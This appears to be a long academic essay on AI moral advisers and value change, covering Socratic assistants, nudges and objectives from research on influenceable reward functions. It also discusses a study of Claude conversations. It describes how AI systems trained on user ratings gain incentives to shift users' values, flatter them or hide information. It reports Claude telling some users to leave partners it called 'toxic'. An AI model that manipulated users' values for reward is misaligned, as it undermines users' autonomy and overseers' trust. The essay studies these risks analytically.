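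Neutral questioning can still move more people to one side, though. If the arguments for eating meat are worse, good questions will move more people away from it than toward it, even if the assistant is unbiased. So a developer can't check for neutrality by counting how many users end up on each side. A better check is to invent users who defend opposite views equally well, then compare how many questions the assistant asks each of them and how hard the questions are.

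### Standards that favour some moral views

Even if the assistant questions everyone equally, its standards of reasoning may not be neutral. Giubilini and colleagues worry that the emphasis on logical argument favours cognitivism, the view that moral statements express beliefs that can be true or false. Some philosophers think these statements express attitudes or feelings instead. If Ruth says she can't bear the thought of the slaughterhouse, an assistant that accepts only arguments may treat her revulsion as irrelevant.

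This is a fair objection to a crude assistant, but a better assistant could ask what she is revolted by and whether she feels the same about other deaths. Philosophers who think morality expresses attitudes can still care whether those attitudes are consistent and well informed.

Demanding an ultimate principle is more clearly partisan. The philosopher W. D. Ross held that we have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and not harming others, and that no formula settles every conflict between them. Suppose Ruth says that animals' suffering and her mother's feelings both matter, and that she has to weigh them again each time. Ross would accept this, but the assistant would press her for a single principle to justify both.

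The plausibility function can favour the majority. Lara and Deckers say that the assistant should not be biased towards common sense, and should only prompt people to think more carefully when their views are far from it. But this means asking people with unusual views more questions, and asking one group more questions is how the assistant in the example above turned so many meat-eaters into vegetarians. In a society that accepted slavery, an assistant with this function would have questioned abolitionists more than slave owners. The function could therefore help to keep moral views from changing, as Lara and Deckers feared that replacement would.

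Cognitive empathy has less moral content than it may seem to. It doesn't commit anyone to kindness, since con artists also need to know how other people feel. But somebody has to choose whose experience Ruth will imagine, and an hour in virtual reality as a sow in a crate would probably affect her differently from an hour as a farmer about to lose the family business.

Lara's reason for including empathy also has moral content. Lara regards it as a formal requirement of morality that moral values be justifiable from an impersonal point of view, one that gives equal consideration to everyone's beliefs and interests. Someone who thinks that loyalty to her family needs no impersonal justification would reject this requirement. It also doesn't settle whether "everyone" includes pigs, which is much of what Ruth wants to know.

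### Whether neutral standards rule out enough

A critic could also object that SocrAI is too neutral. If it has no substantive value to measure progress by, it might only train people to argue well for any position, as the sophists of ancient Greece were notorious for doing.

Lara replies that procedural standards rule out more positions than the critic thinks. Requiring judgements to be consistent, conceptually precise and factually sound would exclude "many of the most widely accepted moral positions". Several incompatible positions would remain, but Lara welcomes this because people can choose their values more freely when they see the full range of defensible ones.

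The reply works for views that depend on a mistake. If the landlord who refuses to let a flat to a foreign family believes that foreigners don't pay their rent, the assistant can ask for his evidence. But he might make no factual claim and simply care more about his own ethnic group, while accepting that landlords from other groups may refuse him in turn. This position is consistent, clear and compatible with the facts. Only the requirement of equal consideration excludes it, and that is the least neutral of Lara's standards.

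So SocrAI can be neutral between the positions its standards allow, but not about the standards themselves. This limited neutrality is still valuable because the standards leave most real disputes open, including Ruth's. If the assistant states its standards openly, she can also argue with them. When it asks for her ultimate principle, she should be able to ask why she needs one and get a serious answer.

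### People who don't want to be questioned

In Plato's early dialogues, the people Socrates questions often become tense and hostile. Lara thinks people will cooperate more if the assistant makes clear, as the midwife does, that it has no doctrine of its own. But Lara concedes that some will still find the questioning unpleasant, and that only people who already see some value in examining their lives will be willing to take part.

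Studies of Socratic tutors on other subjects give some support to both points. Degen (2026) compared a Socratic tutor with an ordinary chatbot for students who were refining research questions. In interviews, some students said the questions irritated them at first but also made them reflect and motivated them to think for themselves. Lee, Yilmaz Soylu and colleagues (2026) found signs that Socratic questioning especially helped fully engaged students. If moral questioning works the same way, an assistant may be most useful to people who already like to reflect and of little use to those who never do.

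People may refuse to be questioned for reasons other than laziness. Someone who has thought for years about whether to eat meat may not want to defend her choice every time she asks for a recipe, and someone who has to decide tonight whether to report a colleague may want advice more than practice in moral reasoning. An assistant that kept questioning them would put its designer's idea of a good life ahead of theirs.

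### What trials have measured

Some recent trials have used Socratic chatbots to discuss moral and political questions. The working paper *Beyond argumentation* describes two experiments with 5,000 participants. In one, an AI system prompted people to give arguments for their position on gun regulation related to mental health. People with extreme positions became significantly more moderate than those who wrote down their reflections, had an AI help them manage their emotions, or had an AI correct their grammar. The comparison with reflective writing is the most useful because it suggests that the questions had an effect beyond that of writing alone.

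Moderation is an odd measure of success for a neutral assistant, though. If people at both ends move towards the middle, the assistant has favoured the middle over both ends, and sometimes the extreme view is correct. People have good reason to hold a position less firmly if they find they can't defend it, but not if they defend it well, so researchers would need to look at the arguments as well as the ratings.

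Mahjabin and Baten (2026) measured intellectual humility, the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong and open to revision. This measure doesn't favour any position on the issue. In a randomised experiment with 400 people, they tested whether a structured dialogue with a language model, including personalised Socratic reflection, could increase it. But more humility isn't always an improvement. Ruth should perhaps be less certain about the moral status of shrimps, but not about whether torturing dogs for fun is wrong.

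*Blackboard's AI Conversations and the Potential of Socratic AI Chatbots* (2026) examined people's reasoning directly. It reports that 79 students of primary education discussed social justice with a questioning chatbot and moved from superficial answers towards more reflective ones that considered context. Educators guided the prompts, which may partly explain the result, so it may not apply to people who use a chatbot alone.

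A trial of neutrality would have to record which questions the chatbot asked people on each side. It should also test those people months later on a new problem without the chatbot, because Lara's main promise is that users will eventually reason better on their own.

### Several interlocutors with open opinions

Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, think neutrality is the wrong aim for a conversation partner. They write that Socrates "was a philosopher, not a neutral librarian." They doubt that an assistant that only checks logic and facts could teach practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation.

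Volkman and Gabriels propose several "AI mentors", each trained in a different moral tradition and arguing openly from it. The mentors would debate with the user and with one another. If Ruth asked about the Easter lamb, a virtual Epictetus might ask why she is so attached to the taste, while a virtual Confucius might ask what refusing the meal would mean to her mother. Volkman and Gabriels compare the mentors to interactive books and the whole system to a library. In 2023 they thought such mentors might already be possible, and cited a version of GPT-3 trained on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work. Experts often mistook the model's answers for Dennett's own.

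This arrangement has an advantage over SocrAI. When Ruth knows that a Stoic is questioning her, she can allow for the Stoic's bias, which she can't do with an assistant that presents itself as having no view. The other mentors may also notice what the Stoic leaves out.

But someone still has to choose the mentors in the library. If five of the six come from traditions that forbid killing animals, Ruth will hear a lively debate that mostly favours one side. The designer would then influence users through the choice of mentors, but users could at least see that choice and ask to add others.

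Volkman and Gabriels admit that so many perspectives could make moral improvement harder, but reply that making things harder is a philosopher's job. Berber worries that users might become indecisive or conclude that no moral principle is valid.

There is little evidence yet that a chatbot mentor teaches more than a book. *Bridging ancient wisdom and cognitive engagement* tested a chatbot based on the *Bhagavad Gita*, a Hindu scripture. Both the chatbot and a reading-based lesson improved people's understanding of moral concepts more than passive exposure did. Patterns of physiological and neural activity differed between the two, but that doesn't show which one makes people wiser.

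### Inspiring people without commanding them

Landes and colleagues argue that moral advisers should be "inspiration machines", because people who only accept a verdict don't gain moral understanding. In their example, Sonja relies on Rahij's authority if he tells her that it is raining. If he points to the window instead, he inspires her to see the rain for herself, and what she then knows no longer depends on him.

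They endorse the Socratic assistant, but their argument doesn't require an assistant to stick to questions. A statement can also inspire if the user thinks it through. Suppose an assistant tells Ruth that eating steak is right because it will give her the most pleasure. She may realise that this had been her reason all along, and that she finds it a poor one.

The difficulty is getting users to take an assistant seriously without obeying it. In an example from Landes and colleagues, Rahij always jokes that Sonja has botched her statistics, so she ignores him when he asks whether she ran the right tests. When a colleague trained in statistics asks the same question, she checks. An assistant needs enough credibility that Ruth checks her reasoning, but not so much that she assumes its question means she made a mistake.

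Inspiration is a good test of participation, but it doesn't guarantee that Ruth's own values determine the result. If Rahij only points Sonja to the window on the rainy side of the house, she looks for herself and still gets a misleading picture of the weather.

### A cold assistant and a friendly chatbot

Lara adds precautions against emotional influence. SocrAI should not look like a human or an animal, because people become attached to companion robots that do. It should not use affective computing, which here means imitating users' emotions and attitudes to win their trust. Users should also be able to pause the conversation and ask SocrAI where its information comes from and why they should trust the source.

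This reverses part of the earlier proposal. Lara and Deckers had suggested that assistants could earn more trust by matching the user's personality and emotional state. Present chatbots are closer to that suggestion, since many have a warm tone and a lifelike voice and adapt to the way the user writes. Companies have a reason to keep them that way, because people in the experiments on flattery rated the flattering chatbot higher.

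Some educational chatbots appeal to emotion on purpose. In *Chatting with an LLM-based AI elicits affective and cognitive processes*, trainee teachers in Germany talked to a chatbot that spoke as a tree in the Amazon rainforest and described its fate under selective logging. One version was designed to be empathic and another to be compassionate. Such a chatbot might help people care about the forest, but it isn't neutral about logging and would break most of Lara's rules.

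A ban on all warmth seems too strict. Lara expects people to get used to a cold assistant, as they got used to telephones and online shopping, and thinks that shy or irritable people may even prefer one. But many others would stop using it. A friendly tone does little harm if Ruth can disagree with the assistant as easily as she agrees. It becomes a problem when she starts softening her answers to avoid disappointing the assistant.

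### What each design gives up

Berber compares the designs on whether people make better moral decisions (effectiveness), whether they still direct themselves (autonomy), and whether their own moral abilities grow or decline (skill).

| Design | Effectiveness | Autonomy | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | High, if the machine judges better than people do | Low: only freedom from coercion remains, and only if people choose to use the machine | Declines, as people stop deciding |
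| Value-based adviser | Changes behaviour, but not for the better if the user's values are bad | High | Could grow or decline |
| Socratic assistant or several interlocutors | Doubtful: slow, and may end in indecision | High | Grows |

The table shows a trade-off between effectiveness and autonomy. Philosophers turned to new methods of moral enhancement partly because education was slow and unreliable. Berber points out that the Socratic designs are themselves a form of moral education and share many of its weaknesses.

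Some of these scores depend on contested assumptions. The value-based adviser scores high on autonomy only if autonomy doesn't require users to take part in the reasoning. The Socratic assistant deserves its score only if it questions both sides fairly, and a real product might not. Effectiveness is the hardest to score, because people have to agree on what counts as a better decision before they can measure it. If half of an assistant's users gave up meat, some would call that a success and others a failure, and the assistant couldn't settle the matter without giving up its neutrality.

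Berber concludes that no single tool can do everything and that people should have several to choose from. Someone with no settled view on animal rights might consult several interlocutors, someone with a view but some doubts might use the Socratic assistant, and someone already convinced might use the value-based adviser. This is a sensible guide to what people will want, but it gives the most confident people the tool that questions them least. The landlord, who is sure of his values, would be matched with the value-based adviser even though he most needs to hear a hard question.

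## By whose values should a change of values be judged?

Suppose a hard question does change the landlord's mind, and a year later he no longer cares which ethnic group his tenants belong to. He is glad of the change, though his earlier self would have called it a betrayal. Most of us would side with the later landlord, largely because we already think the earlier one was wrong. But a company that changes its users' values can be just as sure that it is right. Where people reasonably disagree, as they do about eating meat, we need a way to judge the change that doesn't assume one side is right.

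We could judge a change in someone's values by the values they had before, the values they have afterwards, what they wanted to happen to their values, or how the change came about. Philosophers have long discussed how people should choose when their values will change, but Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, wrote that they had hardly considered what such changes mean for autonomy.

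### Ruth's values before and after

Suppose Ruth decides what to eat by giving animal welfare a weight of 0.2 and taste a weight of 0.8. After some months with a persuasive AI system, these weights are reversed. Eating meat scores 0 on welfare and 1 on taste, while giving it up scores 1 on welfare and 0.3 on taste.

| Choice | By her earlier weights | By her later weights |
|---|---|---|
| Eat meat | 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.80 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 |
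| Give it up | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86 |

Ruth used to eat meat and now doesn't. By her earlier values she has lost 0.36, and by her later values she has gained 0.66.

Now suppose the developer rewards the system for how satisfied Ruth is at the end. If the system leaves her values alone, she keeps eating meat and her final satisfaction is 0.80. If it changes them, her final satisfaction is 0.86. The system therefore gets a higher reward for changing her values, even though she would count the result as a loss by her original values.

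The comparison between 0.80 and 0.86 assumes that a unit of satisfaction is worth the same before and after the change. The loss of 0.36 and the gain of 0.66 don't need this assumption, because each uses only one set of weights. If the later Ruth's units were worth a tenth less, her 0.86 would shrink to about 0.77, and the system would do better to leave her values unchanged. If we rescaled each set of weights so that her favourite option always scored 1, the system would have no reason to prefer either Ruth. No obvious measurement would show which scale is right, but a system trained on star ratings still makes the comparison, because it treats five stars from the later Ruth as equal to five stars from the earlier one.

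The system's incentive also has very little to do with animals. The extra 0.06 exists only because vegetarian food still has some taste. The system could do better still by making Ruth care about only one thing. She would score 1 if she cared only about taste and ate meat, or if she cared only about animal welfare and gave meat up. Caring about both makes her harder to satisfy, because she has to sacrifice some of one for the other.

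### A reward function that can change

Engineers usually give an AI system a fixed reward function, a rule that scores each step the system takes. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when this rule can change. They start from a Markov decision process, a standard model that specifies the possible situations, the actions the system can take, the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, and the reward for each step. They add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers everything that affects how she evaluates a step, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Ruth's θ would be her pair of weights. In this model, an action can change θ as well as the world, and the same step can earn different rewards under different θs.

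If one policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best under every θ the person could reach, nobody has to decide which θ counts. Carroll and colleagues call all other cases normatively ambiguous. In their example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which would make him a believer. Bob now wants the system never to do this, even if he were to become a believer, but as a believer he would want it always to do this. If the system adds up Bob's rewards as he feels them at each step, exposing him lowers the total by 100 at the first step and raises it by 100 at each later one, so exposure gives the higher total from the third step onwards.

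The numbers alone don't show what is wrong with this. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can also fit a story in which the influence looks desirable. For example, Bob might be a boy who hates the piano until his first lessons teach him to love it.

### Judging by earlier values

A system can't corrupt the earlier person's verdict, because she reached it before the system began to influence her. Ruth's verdict is also clear, since giving up meat scores only 0.44 by her earlier weights, so the system should leave her alone.

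But people sometimes need to outgrow their earlier values. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what its user Charlie approves of at the start, including some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging these patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Similarly, if Bob started out as a conspiracy theorist and later lost those beliefs, a system that served his initial values would convert him back.

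*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a milder version of this lock-in. Each user's assistant keeps a record of the user's values and tends to pull the user towards it. The record is a moving average, so it lags behind the user's current values. Suppose a friend's argument has just raised Ruth's weight on animal welfare from 0.2 to 0.8, and the record closes a tenth of the gap at each update. After the first update, the record is at 0.26, so the assistant pulls her back towards values she has abandoned for good reasons. Nora Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that designers must avoid both causing illegitimate changes of values and preventing legitimate ones.

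A system that serves someone's earlier values won't necessarily leave that person alone. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. If he became one, he would hate it. A system that served his initial values would urge him to become a poet, which would change what he wants, and then keep him in poetry despite his new wishes.

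### Better off as judged by whom?

Thaler and Sunstein's standard for nudges, that they should leave people better off "as judged by themselves", doesn't specify when people do the judging. Sunstein (2017) points out in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* that this often makes no difference. For example, Luke wants to take his heart medicine but forgets, and is glad when his doctor texts him reminders. Ted wishes he could stop smoking, and gruesome pictures on the packet get him to stop. Both men would approve of the nudge beforehand and afterwards.

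Mary is a harder case because her preference depends on the default. When the default puts her in a cheap health insurance plan with limited cover, she prefers that plan, but she would have preferred an expensive plan with generous cover if that had been the default. Her approval can't help anyone choose between the defaults, since she would approve of either.

Sunstein accepts this but thinks the standard still rules out some nudges. For example, Gretchen used to enjoy high-calorie lunches, and after her employer moved the salads to the front of the cafeteria, she enjoyed those. If she had disliked the salads, the nudge would have failed the standard. To choose among the nudges that pass, Sunstein would look directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people usually pick when they have to choose for themselves.

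The economist Robert Sugden, whom Sunstein is answering, doubts that each of us has an inner rational agent whose settled preferences would emerge if we stopped making errors. Gretchen's case supports that doubt. She makes no error at either lunch, so asking what she would choose without mistakes doesn't tell us which lunch she really prefers.

Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses nudges toward experiences that change people's values. The person will judge the nudge legitimate afterwards, but only because her values have changed. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, likewise find that people's own judgment gives no definite answer for life-changing experiences, since people may be happy whichever option they choose.

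This is a serious problem when the influence comes from a persuasive AI system. A system good enough at changing values would pass this test, as it would pass Frankfurt's. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) sensibly concludes that stronger influence calls for stronger evidence from other sources, including disclosure, the chance to reverse the change and independent measures of well-being. Measures of well-being would help with Mary, whose medical bills might show which plan suits her. They would help less with Ruth, because they can't settle what she owes to pigs.

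Later values sometimes deserve more trust. In an example from Sunstein, Jonathan used to talk on the phone while driving until vivid warnings made him stop, and now he can't imagine why anyone would do it. He probably judges better than before, because the warnings taught him about a real danger. But a system that merely made him squeamish about phones could have left him just as pleased with the change.

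### Eight objectives and their flaws

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that developers might give a system. Most add up the reward at each step and differ in which θ they use to score it. To apply these objectives to Ruth's case, suppose her weights would not change without the system. Persuading her would take a month and annoy her, lowering the reward by 0.30, though she would stop minding once persuaded.

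| Objective | Values that score each step | What the system does with Ruth | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real-time** | Those she has at that step | Changes her, if it plans far enough ahead | Favours making her easier to satisfy |
| **Final** | Those she has at the end | Changes her | Ignores her earlier objections |
| **Initial** | Those she had at the start | Leaves her alone | Locks in old values, and would still push Derek |
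| **Natural shifts** | Those she would have had without the system | Leaves her alone | Can't improve on how she would have developed, and would still push Derek |
| **Constrained real-time** | Those she has at that step, with no effect on her values allowed | Leaves her alone | May permit little except doing nothing |
| **Myopic** | Those she has now, for the next step only | Leaves her alone | Makes the system less capable, and still allows some influence |
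| **Privileged** | Those that someone has declared correct | Depends on who declares them | Someone has to choose |
| **Unambiguous improvement** | All those she could come to have | Leaves her alone | Often permits only doing nothing |

The final-values objective matters most for chatbots. Carroll and colleagues compare it to the common training method in which people judge answers after reading them. A chatbot can get good ratings this way by winning readers over with flattery or by hiding information.

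The real-time and myopic rows depend on how far ahead the system plans. Persuasion loses 0.30 in the first month, which would take five months to recover at 0.06 a month. A system that planned one month ahead would therefore leave Ruth alone, and one that planned a year ahead would persuade her. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of values and a one-way change between them. If the average reward after the change is higher than any policy could achieve without it, a system that maximises real-time reward will cause the change once it plans far enough ahead.

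Planning only a short way ahead isn't safe either. Clickbait pleases users now but makes them distrust later recommendations. A system that plans one step ahead will therefore use it, while one that plans further ahead may stop because it accounts for the lost trust.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, in the last row, is the most cautious. A policy passes if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every set of values the person could reach. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that no other beats under some values while scoring at least as high under the rest. Persuading Ruth fails because, under her earlier weights, it scores lower than leaving her alone.

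In a case like Bob's, this leaves the system with nothing to do. Doing nothing always passes the first test, but it fails the second if something better also passes the first. Kanwal and Tran (2026) therefore overstate the problem when they say in *Constructive Alignment* that doing nothing always satisfies the objective. Suppose the system taught Ruth to cook vegetarian food that scored 0.8 on taste. Giving up meat would then score 0.84 by her earlier weights (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.8) and 0.96 by her later ones, both higher than the scores for eating meat. The objective would favour teaching her to cook over leaving her alone.

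Another response is to compromise between the earlier and later values. In a project description for the University of Bristol, Pettigrew compares a person's values at different times to the judgements of a group, and looks for a way to combine those values. If Ruth's two sets of weights count equally, eating meat scores 0.50 and giving it up scores 0.65. But Ruth will have the later values only if the system gives them to her, so counting them gives the company some control over the result. Combining values therefore seems better suited to people planning their own lives than to companies deciding whether to change a user's values.

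### Wishes about one's own values

Earlier values can include preferences about one's own preferences. Ruth, for example, may wish that she enjoyed steak less. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, call this a meta-preference. It resembles Frankfurt's second-order desire, but they are also interested in how people want their tastes to develop. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them because he feels he is missing out. People can also care about how their preferences are changed. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call these wishes preference-change preferences. Ruth might welcome a change of heart that came from a good argument but object to the same change if it came from six months of calf photographs.

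Ashton and Franklin use this idea against designs that aim to remove a system's incentive to alter its users. Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed a recommender that would serve each user according to the preferences they would have had had they never used it. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proposed stopping a system from using changes in preference as a means to its goal. An earlier design by Carroll and colleagues penalised shifts that differed from those random recommendations would produce. Ashton and Franklin object that none of these designs takes account of whether the user welcomes the shift. A recommender built not to affect the mushroom-hater's tastes would not help him.

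They would have the system predict how a recommendation would change the user and ask permission first, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. Ruth might see a notice that people with her habits who watch this series usually end up eating less meat.

This seems the right default for changes that a company sets out to cause, but it has limits. Ashton and Franklin admit that a system might first change a user's meta-preferences and then get her permission. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones, but leave open how easily a system could change them. A user's wishes can also conflict over time. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to forget that and order her a burger. She may be thinking clearly both times, unlike Ulysses at the mast.

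The landlord raises a different problem, because he may wish never to soften towards foreigners. If his wishes decided everything, nobody could legitimately argue with him. People are surely entitled to refuse hidden influence on their values, and to end a conversation. But if he asks a chatbot whether to let the flat to the foreign family and it gives him an honest argument for doing so, the chatbot doesn't wrong him merely because he had hoped not to change.

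### Reaching for values one does not yet hold

Permission works best when people know what they are agreeing to, but someone who hopes to acquire a new value can't yet fully appreciate it. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls the effort to acquire a new value "aspiration". Callard's *Proleptic Reasons* describes a woman who sets out to appreciate classical music. The woman can't yet hear most of what makes it good, but she knows that her appreciation is defective and wants to improve it. Callard calls her reason for trying "proleptic", meaning roughly that it anticipates a value she has only partly grasped.

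Callard argues that no ordinary reason can justify learning to value something new. Doing so isn't a way of satisfying the values one already has, so no calculation from those values will favor it. Ruth's table has the same limitation. Suppose she gives animal welfare a weight of 0.2, suspects that this is too low, and starts volunteering at an animal sanctuary on Sundays to find out what she has been missing. The likely result is still a loss of 0.36 by her earlier weights, even though she held those weights when she chose to start.

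*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of Callard's book, objects that her aspirants have no actual desire for what they pursue, only an intellectual respect for it. Ruth may simply like pigs and want to spend more time with them. If such ordinary desires explain most cases, we don't need a new type of reason. But we would still need to distinguish someone who is trying to change from someone whom a system is changing.

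The main difference is who does the work of changing the person's values. According to The Philosophers' Magazine's *Aspiration*, Callard argues that people change their values through an activity, not by making one decision and letting the change unfold. An assistant could help with that activity by finding Ruth a sanctuary or asking what she noticed there, but it couldn't treat her first remark about wanting to care more as permission for everything that followed. As she understands the value better each month, she can better judge whether she still wants to go on, so the assistant should keep asking her.

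### Judging how the change came about

Bob's story suggested judging a change of values by the process that produced it, since the same numbers could fit indoctrination or piano lessons. A process standard needs a criterion for telling the two apart that isn't just a list of outcomes its author likes.

A person's choices alone don't show whether an adviser should follow their earlier or later values. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger version of the earlier kidney experiment, with 404 people. Answers again varied from session to session, but some participants also came to rely increasingly on whichever fact about the patients mattered most to them. They may have been working out what they thought, in which case an adviser should follow their later choices, or they may have been tired, in which case it should prefer the earlier ones. Keswani and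 colleagues couldn't tell which from the choices and concluded that researchers need to ask people for their reasons. No AI system was trying to persuade anyone in this study, and such persuasion would make the choices even harder to interpret.

Kanwal and Tran try to write limits on the process into a system's objective. Under their proposal, the system may improve a person's well-being only if it doesn't add to the factual errors that shape her preferences or put her short-term wants too much in conflict with her deeper values. She must also approve, at the end, of the whole course of events. That requirement has the same weakness as the final-values objective, because the system may have changed her by then.

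To guard against this, they cap how far the system may move her from where she would have been under some baseline, such as no system or, for a student, a human tutor. In their formula, part of the cap limits distance, although they describe it as a limit on speed. If the limit were 0.05 and Ruth's weight on welfare would otherwise have stayed at 0.2, the system could move it to 0.24 in a day but not to 0.3, however slowly it went. Another part limits the total distance added up over time, so even a small change will exceed that limit if it lasts long enough.

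Such a cap is reasonable protection when nobody can tell good influence from bad, but it measures only the amount of influence, not its quality. A chatbot would break the cap if it changed Ruth's mind completely with her friend's argument about dogs and pigs. It would comply if it used a little shame each week but kept her just within the limit.

A better process standard would be based on what changed her mind. The criteria would be whether the chatbot told her its aim, whether she heard the best case for the other side, whether the facts were right, and whether she could easily have stopped. Christman's test, whether she would still accept the value after learning how she got it, is a useful additional check.

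Designers could also imagine someone with the opposite aim using their method. Suppose the company that wants Ruth to give up meat learned that a meat producer was using the same chatbot design, with the same disclosures and the same way of choosing facts, to win vegetarians back. If the company would call that manipulation, it should call its own chatbot manipulative too. If it would accept the producer's chatbot as fair argument, it is at least applying a standard that doesn't depend on who is right about meat. Passing this test wouldn't show that Ruth's new values were better than her old ones, since people can reason carefully and openly and still be wrong. But her earlier self would have much less reason to object to how her values were changed, even if she would have hated the result.

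## How are these tests applied to AI systems in use?

Conversation records make it easier to judge how someone's values changed, and companies that run chatbots have millions of them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that it might be overriding users' judgement. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so the company was partly studying its own product.

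### What counts as a distorted value judgement

The study treats a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements are not true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. The second of these is a distorted value judgement. "Values" here means deep principles that guide someone across many situations, not passing preferences. In one example, a woman who thinks a forest matters talks to a chatbot about a plan to clear it, and the chatbot gradually pressures her into accepting that economic needs come first. She has the facts right and doesn't notice the pressure, but her judgement no longer reflects her own values.

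This is close to Lara's source requirement. But Sharma and colleagues don't object to deference itself, because adults sometimes choose to rely on an authority and the resulting judgements may fit their values. On this view, Ruth could accept her religious teacher's ruling on meat without being disempowered, though her judgement would not be autonomous by Lara's definition. Sharma and colleagues treat lost skills similarly. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment if the person needs it to judge by her own values, but forgetting how to navigate by the stars because she has GPS does not.

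A transcript rarely shows what a user's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion. They looked for users who delegated moral judgements to Claude, since Claude's values could then override the users' own.

| Potential | What the conversation looks like |
|---|---|
| **None** | Claude helps the user clarify her own values and offers several perspectives |
| **Mild** | She occasionally asks for its opinion, and it may subtly influence her, but she stays in charge |
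| **Moderate** | She regularly asks it for verdicts, such as whether she is a good person |
| **Severe** | She systematically hands over moral judgement, for example by trusting only its ethical guidance |

The definition concerns the source of a judgement, while the scale mostly measures participation. This difference matters in Ruth's conversation with the campaigning chatbot, which hides its aim and leaves out the case for eating meat. She argues back and makes up her own mind, so she delegates nothing. A rater would probably choose "mild", which would leave the conversation out of the study's main results because they cover only moderate and severe cases.

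### Rating 1.5 million conversations

The conversations took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant ones, such as those that were purely technical. It also removed those in which the user showed malicious intent, because the researchers thought an AI system should not empower people to do harm. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest and looked for signs of actual distortion where the potential for distortion was moderate or severe. It then summarised the conversations, and software grouped similar summaries so that the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

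More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level in every case except the severe ones. The first filter also discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations had severe potential for distorted value judgements. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, as when Claude confirmed a delusion, was the most common kind, at 0.076 per cent of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of this kind.

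Actual distortion was rarer. The model detected distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations (about 720) and distorted actions in 0.018 per cent (about 270). It detected no distorted value judgements in the 1.5 million conversations. If it had caught every visible case, this would suggest a rate below about one in 500,000 (the usual 95 per cent upper limit, 3 ÷ 1,500,000). But this limit applies only to distortion that a user reveals in the same conversation.

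Relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of moderate or severe potential, at about 8 per cent for the three kinds combined. Society and culture came next, along with health and wellness, at about 5 per cent each. Software development made up about 40 per cent of all use but had a rate below 1 per cent.

When users asked Claude to make value judgements for them, they mostly wanted it to judge other people in their lives. Many also asked whether they had behaved rightly or whether a relationship could last. In some groups of severe cases, Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them, without asking what the users considered acceptable in a relationship. Nearly all of the users had asked for such judgements, and few objected. These cases look more like users choosing to let Claude's values replace their own than like Claude pushing its values on them.

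### What users thought of these conversations

The researchers also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more often than average. This held for distortion of beliefs, of value judgements and of actions.

These data included some actual distortion of value judgements, and users rated those conversations well below average. The ratings were low partly because expressions of regret were among the main signs the researchers used to identify these cases. By contrast, users who had adopted distorted beliefs gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

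The high ratings for potential distortion don't prove that people prefer to be told what to think, because each rating applied to a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a chatbot that asked about her own values instead. Potential distortion became more common over the year, especially from about June 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether Claude had changed, its users had changed, or different people had started leaving ratings.

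### Changes of mind that do not count

A chatbot can change someone's moral view without distorting it, and the study's criteria exclude four kinds of case.

Thoughtfully integrating a new view doesn't count as distorted judgement. Ruth might hear the comparison between pigs and dogs, look for a flaw in it, and then accept the comparison. This resembles Dworkin's 1976 test, which required critical reflection free from interference. A transcript can show the reflection, but interference is harder to see because Ruth might write the same careful message to the candid chatbot and to the campaigning one. A classifier could tell the two cases apart only by noticing which arguments never came up.

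Clarifying values a person already holds doesn't count either. Suppose Ruth writes, "I think I've always cared about this more than I admitted." The concern is hers on Frankfurt's test if she wants it to motivate her. But the classifier has no information about what she cared about last year, and a value that a chatbot has just suggested might also feel like something she has discovered about herself.

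People can also explore a view without adopting it, as Ruth would if she asked for the best defence of factory farming before a debate. She would be like Frankfurt's doctor, who wanted to feel an addict's craving but not to act on it. This is probably the easiest exclusion to apply during the conversation, but the transcript won't show whether she gradually comes to accept the view over the following month.

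The last exclusion covers revising a judgement after a factual correction. Ruth might stop buying "farmhouse" bacon on learning that the word does not indicate how the pigs lived. Her values stay the same and she applies them better. Tarsney's test, which compares a person's choice with the one she would make if fully informed, gives the same result. A classifier can check whether a correction is true, but it will have more trouble detecting a series of true corrections that all favour one side, because each looks harmless by itself.

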